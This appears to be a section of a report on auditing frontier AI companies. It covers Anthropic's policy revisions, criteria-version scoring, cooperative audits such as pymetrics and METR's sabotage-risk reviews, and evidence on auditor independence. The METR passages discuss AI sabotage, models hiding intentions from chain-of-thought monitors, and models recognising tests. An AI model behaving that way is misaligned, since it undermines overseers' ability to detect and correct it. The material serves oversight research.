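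The most important removal came in version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic will still delay development if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon build a comparably capable model. It will also delay if its safeguards are weaker than those of rivals with such models and it has strong evidence that all of those rivals can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Both conditions are hard to establish, and Anthropic itself judges whether they are met.

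Outside reaction was divided. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, judged that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow. They welcomed the new reports, though these still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them made future agreements harder, although he thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. In a second post, he concluded that the new policy rests on trust because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

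Formally, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no right to comment first.

### A threshold that moved as models approached it

Since February, Anthropic has twice rewritten its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean that researchers became twice as productive. Version 3.1 made clear that AI capabilities had to advance at twice the usual pace. If, in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. At twice that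 pace, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

In version 3.4, Anthropic settled a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI brought it back to the old pace. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but with no visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of a runaway process in which progress keeps getting faster.

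This version took effect on 8 July, a week before the assessment date in Anthropic's next risk report. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. When a result is this close to the limit, the definition can determine whether a model crosses it.

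Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic changed the definition to avoid crossing the threshold, and later events suggest it did not. On 10 November the company declared the threshold met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had also disclosed the revision, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Giving the result under both the old and the new wording would let readers see whether the revision had affected the result.

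Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to meet the safeguards before training or deploying further models. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold triggers a list of company plans, such as keeping comprehensive logs of AI development, and an outside review if the public risk report leaves out important information. Although Anthropic had dropped its earlier promise, it did something close to what it had promised on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up.

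The pause weakens the claim that looser rules always lead to looser conduct. But an auditor can't check a voluntary pause as they could a binding one, because no criterion sets when it must begin or what must happen before it ends. The text may also change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

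There may also now be more than one version of the criteria to choose from. Anthropic deals with some legal requirements in separate documents to keep its main policy focused on the worst risks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists criticisms from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker and has no binding provisions on using models inside the company. If two documents cover the same risk, an auditor should state which one supplied the criteria and judge the company against the stricter one.

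### Comparing scores across versions

Suppose an auditor gives a company 82 points out of 100 under version 1 of the criteria. The board then publishes version 2, which adds tests of internal models with their safeguards off. The auditor marks the company again for the same year under version 2 and gives it 64. A year later it scores 70.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 82 | 64 |
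| Second year | Not used | 70 |

The company's score rose from 64 to 70 on the new criteria, the only version that the auditor used in both years. If the auditor published only one score each year, readers would see a fall from 82 to 70 and conclude that the company had become less safe. That 12-point fall combines an 18-point drop caused by the change in criteria (from 82 to 64) with the company's 6-point gain.

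Running both versions for one year solves the problem because auditors score the same company under both. Any difference between the scores of 82 and 64 must come from the criteria, apart from marking errors. The overlap would also expose a revision that made the criteria easier. If most companies scored higher under version 2 on the same evidence, the board would have to explain why.

Adding 18 points to later scores wouldn't reliably convert them back to version 1, because the revision can affect companies differently. A rival that had already tested its internal models might score 80 under version 1 and 74 under version 2, losing only six points and overtaking the first company. The auditor therefore needs to mark every company under both versions. If marking errors have a standard deviation of three points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points,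 so a gain of six could be partly due to marking error.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The first edition, in December 2024, used 42 indicators, and the second, in July 2025, used 33. The institute does not appear to have graded the companies on both lists in the same edition, so a better grade in the second could be due to better conduct, the new list or both.

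### Do principles lead to better audits than rules?

Manheim and colleagues write that standards based on principles lead to better auditing than those based on rules, citing two works on financial reporting, Schipper (2003) and Peytcheva (2014). Schipper, then a member of the US accounting standards board, wrote an essay on how to design accounting standards and did not measure the quality of audits. Peytcheva and co-authors studied how the two kinds of standard affect auditors' motivation and the evidence they ask for. This is closer to the question, but auditors who ask for better evidence may not find more problems. We can't tell from either work whether an AI auditor with a principle would catch a dangerous model that an auditor with a rule would miss. A principle may still help, because the auditor has to explain why the evidence is enough and can't stop once a number is below the limit.

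Anthropic has had trouble with both specific and general criteria. In 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that its models were far enough from its thresholds, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. By February 2026 it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached one AI research threshold, and wrote that doing so took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The later threshold specified a number, a doubling of the pace, but Anthropic still had to rewrite it twice.

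Manheim and colleagues expect a mixture of principles, which set the aim, and rules, which set a minimum. For the chemical weapon claim, the rules could set minimum requirements, such as registering every trial in advance and testing with safeguards off. The board could then update the rules often and the principle rarely. A company that passed every test could still fail if other evidence pointed to danger.

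### A procedure for revising a criterion

A standing board could guard against most of these failures with five steps, illustrated here with the hypothetical weapon rule and its limit of five percentage points.

1. The board starts a revision when a set trigger occurs. Triggers could include an incident that the rule failed to anticipate, signs that models recognise the test, or results that no longer separate careful companies from careless ones. Any auditor can report a trigger, so the board doesn't depend on companies to admit that a test is obsolete. A yearly review catches anything the triggers miss.

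2. Whoever proposes a change gives reasons in writing and labels it as tighter, looser or neutral. If a company wants to raise the limit from five points to eight, it has to show that the extra help is harmless. The cost of meeting the old limit isn't enough. It must also disclose its own latest result, because a company at 5.5 points has an obvious interest.

3. Auditors try the draft on old cases, including some models known to be dangerous and some known to be safe. Two teams apply it separately to the same evidence. If they often disagree, the wording isn't ready.

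4. During a transition period of one audit cycle, auditors apply both versions to every company and publish both results. The old version decides who passes until a fixed date, and the new one decides afterwards. Companies cannot choose between them.

5. The board publishes the old text, the new text, the reasons, the votes and members' conflicts of interest in a permanent log. Anthropic already does part of this. It publishes marked-up copies of many versions, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves old safety goals with the dates on which the company met or changed them. But authors should not have the last word on how important a change is. Anthropic's web page describes the changes in version 3.1 as not significantly affecting the substance, while the log in the policy itself acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the AI research threshold.

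If a danger is too urgent to wait for a full revision cycle, the board could tighten a criterion at once, but the change would lapse after six months unless the government approved it. Loosening a criterion would always require approval first. This mainly delays the changes that companies have the strongest reason to seek, but it doesn't protect the criteria completely. A large company might support a tighter rule because its smaller rivals can't afford to comply, so the board should also ask who benefits from a change that looks strict.

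## What does an auditor gain by working with the audited company?

A board that revises audit criteria needs auditors who notice when a test has stopped working. Most of the evidence for that is inside the audited companies, and an auditor sees more of it by working closely with them.

### From public access to help with repairs

An auditor with only public access can test the product that customers get. To check the chemical weapon claim, the auditor could ask the released model for help and count how often it refuses. This tests the safeguards, but a model that refuses may still be capable of explaining how to make the weapon. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that caps on the number of queries may leave the auditor with too little data for reliable statistics. The auditor also can't test the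 model until it is released, so if it is dangerous, the public already has access to it.

Private access lets the auditor test the model before release with its refusals switched off, to find out whether it has a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three grades of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That reasoning can show whether a poor answer came from inability or from a refusal. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gave to possible next words, which can make scores less noisy. White-box access is full access, including training the model further, so the auditor could check whether a little extra chemistry training makes a harmless model dangerous. Access is less useful when the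 auditor has little time to use it. For example, the evaluators Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An auditor with full access to a model still needs confidential documents, such as the records of the volunteer trial, to see how the company reached its conclusion about the model. These could show which version of the model the volunteers used, and whether the company ran other trials that it didn't report.

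The company usually chooses which documents an auditor sees, and those documents can leave out things the staff know. An auditor who also interviews staff can check whether the people who ran a trial believe the official account of it. For example, a chemist might mention that several volunteers described as unskilled had taken chemistry at university.

An auditor working on site can also check that staff follow the documented procedures. Manheim and colleagues accept evaluators working inside a company under confidentiality agreements, as some now do at AI companies, because free access to engineers can make an evaluation much more effective. They want the agreements published so that readers know what the auditor is not allowed to disclose.

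An auditor who helps with repairs can learn what caused a fault and whether the fix works on the company's real systems. But at the next audit, the auditor would have to judge its own work, which is known as a self-review threat. The auditor can learn much of the same with less risk to its independence by letting the company design the fix and only retesting it.

In principle, a company's internal audit function has the deepest access of any auditor. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and should have unrestricted access to internal information. The team can examine the models, the systems around them (such as controls on who can copy a model), and the company's governance, including who may approve a release. Because findings about models go out of date fastest and findings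 about governance slowest, internal auditors could spend much of their effort on matters that outside testers rarely see.

Internal auditors report to the company's own board, so outsiders can't rely on them alone, but an outside auditor can still learn a lot from their records. Manheim and colleagues would be suspicious of a company with no record of catching its own failures, because a responsible company should find some before the auditor arrives.

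### The pymetrics audit

The term "cooperative audit" comes from a 2021 study of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. For each job, an employer's best staff play the games, and pymetrics trains a model to pick out applicants who play similarly. The company said it released only models that met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, each group's pass rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, if 50% of white applicants pass, at least 40% of Black applicants must pass.

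*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes a test of this claim in the summer of 2020. The auditors, from Northeastern University in Boston, called their method cooperative because they did not work for pymetrics but had privileged access to its code, data and internal documents. They also spent a day with its staff. Later, to check that the code they had examined was the code in use, they watched a data scientist build and release a model.

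Pymetrics and the auditors agreed on the scope in advance. The auditors would check whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, whether models used race or gender as inputs, and whether bad data, careless staff or the way pymetrics prepared its data could undermine the test. They would not question the rule itself or look at combined groups such as Black women. They also would not examine whether the games predict performance at work or the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

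pymetrics paid $104,465 in three instalments under its contract with Northeastern University, which the auditors put online. The money went to the university as a grant, and Wilson and colleagues say all of it arrived before they delivered their findings, so payment could not depend on the result. They had considered working for free, but worried that this would set a precedent under which only people with other funding could afford to be auditors.

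The contract gave pymetrics 30 days to respond before the auditors, Wilson and colleagues, published anything. The company could ask them to remove trade secrets but could not edit the report. If the report contained a negative finding, pymetrics could start repairs at once and have them described beside the finding. The auditors also kept their tests secret from the company, but the contract had already described one of them, which used training data made up entirely or almost entirely of white men.

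pymetrics passed. The code applied the rule correctly, the models did not use race or gender as inputs, and the auditors could not produce a biased model that the software failed to flag. They did find that nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing an untested model. However, the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. An outsider who only played the games could not have established any of this.

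Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, criticised both the audit and the conference that published it. The company had paid for the work and limited its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, including its chief executive. Young and colleagues doubted that the paper would have been submitted if the results had been unfavourable to the company. The company then advertised its product as "independently audited". Wilson and colleagues had disclosed these ties and wrote that the company's staff did not alter the methods or results. But by naming the chief executive as an author, they gave up much of the appearance of independence that their contract had protected.

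The limits on scope mattered more. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, analysed more than 4 million real applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that 10.62% of the 1,746 positions fell short of the four-fifths rule for Black applicants. Pymetrics' own analysis had missed this because it pooled all positions and employers.

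The later study doesn't show that the first audit was wrong. Wilson and colleagues tested models before release on a reference group of past players, and real applicants for a particular job may differ from that group. The audit answered the agreed question correctly, but a customer who read "independently audited" might well have thought it covered real hiring. The later study also depended on cooperation from pymetrics, which supplied the data voluntarily under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' independence.

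### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report describes itself as practice for possible future duties under the company's safety policy. Anthropic released it with an internal review and a review by METR.

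METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR had seen the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour. It also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions its assessment would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, and then requested more detail in five areas. The questions were published without Anthropic's answers.

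In one of these requests, METR asked for details about Anthropic's claim that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and monitors that read its reasoning would then miss them. Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible, so it revised parts of its report. An auditor with access only to the model would have struggled to discover this.

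METR also wanted to check the written answers against what employees believed. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes the interview as a welcome way to address the worry that AI developers lie about their safety testing. The method is promising, but one interview is only weak evidence that the written answers match what employees believe.

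METR's main disagreement was that the model might reason towards harmful goals without any sign of this in its chain of thought. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. Anthropic addressed many of them by changing its report, and the published review lists nine minor issues and three significant ones.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent its draft on 11 February, and METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. METR sent a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. The revisions led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

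METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it had two major objections. It thought Anthropic's tests for harmful goals might be unreliable because the model could recognise them as tests. It also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally given a more positive answer but changed it after the company followed up, and METR feared that the follow-up had pressured them.

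The five changed answers were already in a public document about the model, so a careful outsider could have raised the same objection. METR writes that the redacted passages had no large influence on its conclusions. Anthropic's private answers had more effect on the details. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic check by staff suggested that these tasks were no worse than the rest, so METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment on covert behaviour, so the model was probably less capable of such behaviour than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

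The May review was the most critical of the three. METR (2026) found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequately supported. Anthropic had again used a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR still accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

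### What METR could publish

For the two sabotage reviews, METR examined every proposed redaction. It judged how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was true, whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could see which parts of the argument had gaps. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added some information about how it had compared different models' abilities.

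The March 2026 report had five redactions, each with a footnote. METR accepted them all but corrected two of the labels. A passage that Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and one withheld for "public safety" also protected the company's own security. METR thought that some information in one passage could have been public. This review is useful because readers would otherwise have to rely on the company's explanation of why something is missing. However, METR reviewed only the report's text and did not assess whether the report should have included everything Anthropic had disclosed in private messages.

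Anthropic also checked METR's reviews for confidential information before publication. These checks led to no changes in 2025. In March 2026, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic could also have vetoed that whole review, a power that METR says it wants to end in future agreements.

METR negotiated different terms for an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before publication.

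However, until a company had approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public being told. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It says that it depends on good relationships with companies and that this influenced its choices. METR therefore had more control over the final text than in March, but readers knew less about what was missing.

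### Repairing a failure without hiding it

Manheim and colleagues raise the main objection to close collaboration, which is that an audit can effectively become a stage of product development and stop being a check on the company. Suppose an auditor finds that the model in the weapon case gives dangerous help. The company fixes the fault, and the auditor tests the model again and reports that it passed. Readers never learn that the company's own tests missed the fault and may have missed others.

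Manheim and colleagues compare AI safety audits with financial audits, in which auditors report material misstatements as well as having them corrected. A firm that misled its auditors about one figure is less believable about the rest, even after it corrects that figure. When a company fixes a fault secretly, other companies also can't learn what went wrong. Manheim and colleagues use "failed audit" to mean one that records a fault. A failed audit doesn't necessarily block a release, because they leave that decision to regulators and lawmakers.

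An auditor who works with the company can help get faults fixed sooner, which reduces risk sooner. If the company can fix a fault in a week but the report takes two months, waiting for publication would expose the public for about seven more weeks. Publishing before the fix would be worse, because it would tell attackers about a weakness they could still exploit. Companies may also show auditors less if every fault is published.

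These are good reasons to repair the fault before publishing, but they don't justify leaving it out of the report. Under the pymetrics contract, the company would have had time to make repairs, and readers would have seen the original finding alongside them. Some technical details might have to stay secret for longer, but an auditor can usually say that a serious fault existed without explaining how to exploit it.

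METR's reviews show that what readers can learn about a company's corrections depends on how much detail is published. In a 2025 appendix, METR described Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure, so readers know that the first answer was too favourable. For most of the other issues that Anthropic resolved, readers have only the totals and cannot tell whether the company corrected loose wording or serious errors.

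METR has since answered the objection much better. It published its reviews of both versions of the Opus 4.6 report, with a list of the issues it had removed. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original version. METR did the same in May, so the miscounted survey response will stay on record even if Anthropic corrects it. Readers still can't check the issues that METR dropped because of private answers.

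The reviews are weaker evidence that collaboration reduces risk. All three covered models already in public use, and most of the changes they prompted were to the text of Anthropic's reports. A better report can improve later decisions but doesn't make a released model safer. The closest the reviews came to prompting a change to the models themselves was in 2025, when METR advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning. Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models, and METR called those steps promising.

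A company's power to stop publication can also hide a failure. If Anthropic had vetoed the March review, people would probably have noticed, because METR was free throughout to say that it was reviewing the report. But in the four-company exercise, a company that disliked its private results could have withdrawn without any public sign that it had taken part.

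## How do payment and closeness affect auditors in other fields?

METR says that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and that this influenced what it published. Auditors in other fields have depended on the organisations they check for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the effects. An audited organisation may pay or employ the auditor, or its staff may know the auditor well. These ties often occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, paying auditors from a public fund wouldn't stop them from becoming friends with the staff they audit.

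### What an honest report can cost

The standard economic argument comes from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*. Simunic and Stein (1986) explain it in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor's first year with a client is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the client works. Firms competing for a new client bid less than the first year will cost them because they expect to earn the money back later, when the work is cheaper. They lose those profits if the client changes auditor, which gives the client power over the auditor even without a bribe or threat.

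The temptation can be written as an inequality. An auditor who cares only about money will conceal a problem if

q × R > p × L

Here R is the future profit the auditor expects from this client, and q is how much more likely the client is to leave if the auditor reports the problem. L is everything the auditor would lose if someone discovered the concealment, including other clients, and p is the probability of discovery. The left side is the expected loss from reporting the problem, and the right side is the expected loss from concealing it.

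Suppose q is 50%, p is 10%, and discovery would cost the auditor every client. One auditor has a large client worth $10 million in future profit and a few small ones worth $2 million in total. Reporting a problem at the large client has an expected cost of $5 million (0.5 × 10), while concealing it has an expected cost of $1.2 million (0.1 × 12), so this auditor does better by concealing it. Another auditor has 20 clients worth $10 million each. Reporting a problem at one of them still has an expected cost of $5 million, but concealing it has an expected cost of $20 million (0.1 × 200), so this auditor does better by reporting it.

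If all clients are worth the same, the break-even number of clients is q divided by p, which is five in this example. If the chance of discovery fell to 2%, an auditor would need more than 25 clients for honesty to be more profitable. A fine could have the same effect as extra clients, but it would have to exceed $38 million for the auditor with one large client.

DeAngelo called the profits from other clients a "collateral bond" and concluded that larger audit firms would be more independent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, emphasises how widely a firm spreads its fee income. This differs somewhat from size, because a large firm can still depend heavily on one client.

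Simunic and Stein called the argument mechanistic and pointed out that nobody had shown auditors' costs fall significantly as they get to know a client. The early evidence on firm size was also weak. They describe a study of 51 companies that switched between the eight largest audit firms and smaller ones. The companies' share prices moved in the expected directions, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

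The inequality also treats an audit firm as a single decision-maker. A firm with thousands of clients may have good reason to be honest, while the career of the partner in charge of its biggest account depends on keeping that client. Another assumption is that auditors know when they are concealing something.

### Bias that auditors don't notice

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) present a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If this is right, heavier penalties won't help much, because auditors who believe their own conclusions don't think they have anything to fear.

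Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether conflicts of interest bias judgment in three experiments. The first involved 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second.

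An eight-point difference from one line of instructions is striking because the auditors had no money at stake and never met a client. They also had reason to watch for bias. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias". But the cases were hypothetical, and the auditors' own estimates of the correct accounting figures did not differ significantly between the two groups.

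The other two experiments, each with 112 members of the public, tested what causes the bias. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and two agents, one advising each side on the price of an invented company. Afterwards, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on, so they had a reason to be accurate and none to favour their side.

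In the second experiment, the agents' private valuations still favoured their own side. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected them but thought it had moved their valuations by less than $1 million on average. The researchers had paid some agents a flat fee, paid others according to the price their side obtained, and offered others the prospect of future business. The type of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations.

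In the third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their client, some sat beside the client and exchanged only paperwork, and some first chatted with the client for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents again gave much higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who had never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

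These results are good evidence that taking a side is enough to bias someone, even with a small reward for accuracy. But they only weakly support the idea that payment and friendship don't matter, because each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, too few to detect a moderate effect, and a few minutes of small talk is very different from working beside someone for years.

### The Gujarat experiment

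The best evidence on payment comes from real audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court order had required certain polluting plants to choose and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the state regulator.

Under the scheme, the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

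For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 plants subject to these audits in two regions, randomly assigned about half to the new system, and left the rest under the old one.

The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
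2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

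Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old system. These showed that the ordinary auditors had often reported plants as compliant when they were over the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit, and 73% of all their readings fell in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, only 19% fell in that band and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of compliant readings was about 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' readings.

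Under the new system, that gap fell by roughly 80%, to about five points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. However, auditors in the new system still reported too many smoke readings just under the limit.

Pollution was also lower at plants in the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it was concentrated among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by noting that the regulator rarely cut off a plant's electricity or threatened closure unless the plant was far over the limit. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old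 system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each part separately would have required several groups with different combinations, and 473 plants were too few for that. Some parts may also work only together. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat measurements. A higher fee without checks might just increase the auditor's profit, and a randomly assigned auditor paid less than the work cost would still have a reason to invent readings.

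Under the new system, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the comparison is over time, not between randomly chosen groups. At plants under the old system, auditors also became more accurate after a repeat measurement at one of the plants they audited there, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work. Extra income alone probably did not make auditors more honest, because a firm working under both systems had the extra money in both.

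The results also help separate the effect of payment from that of familiarity. Plants under the old system already had to change audit firms every three years, and the audits were still largely false. Rotation didn't help much when each new firm also needed to please the plant.

They are consistent with the laboratory experiments, where paying for accuracy failed to remove the bias. An auditor who makes up a reading knows it is false and can stop when the incentives change, but one who has sincerely talked themselves into a favourable view of an ambiguous case may not be able to.

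### Factory auditors who return

Large brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories shouldn't have affected the results.

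Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before, or about 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5. They reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. Both estimates adjust for factories' general tendency to have fewer violations with each successive audit.

Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may become too close to the managers, and also that they tend to recheck what they noticed last time and miss new problems. Either would reduce the number of problems they report, and the data can't distinguish between them. Even a returning auditor with perfect integrity might therefore need a colleague who is new to the audit.

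Both effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid often had little control over the audit. A plant in Gujarat paid its auditor and could also choose it. The comparison is rough because the countries, industries and measures all differ, but it suggests that control over the auditor's next contract matters more than who pays.

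This study is weaker evidence than the experiment. The auditing company assigned people mainly by language and availability rather than at random, and nobody repeated the audits to count the violations that teams missed. A returning auditor might report fewer violations partly because the factory had learned what that auditor cared about and fixed those problems.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a US energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and exaggerating profits. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing. Andersen staff worked in Enron's building, and several of them moved to jobs at Enron. When a technical specialist at Andersen objected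 to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took the specialist off the account.

Once investigators became interested, Andersen employees destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

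DeAngelo's argument implies that Andersen should have stayed independent of Enron. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen was risking far more revenue from other clients than it earned from Enron, and it lost all of it. Perhaps its leaders thought discovery was very unlikely, or the people making the decisions were thinking of their own largest client rather than the whole firm. They may also have convinced themselves that the accounts were acceptable.

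Enron is the most famous case of failed auditor independence, but it is poor evidence about which ties compromise auditors because nearly every possible tie between auditor and client was present. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando note that academic research had given this ban little support. They argue that the earlier studies' methods could have hidden its benefits, and report stronger evidence of a problem when auditors depend on fees from those services.

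### Inspectors who work on site

Some inspectors spend years inside an organisation without being paid by it, while others are on its payroll. Comparing the two groups helps to show how closeness and payment each affect inspectors.

| Who does the checking | Who pays them | Who employs them | Contact with the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat, old system | The plant | An audit firm | Three visits a year |
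| Factory labour auditors | The brand or the factory | An auditing company | Occasional visits, sometimes by the same person |
| US nuclear resident inspectors | The regulator | The regulator | Daily, for years |
| New York Fed bank examiners | The New York Fed | The New York Fed | A standing team for each of the largest banks |
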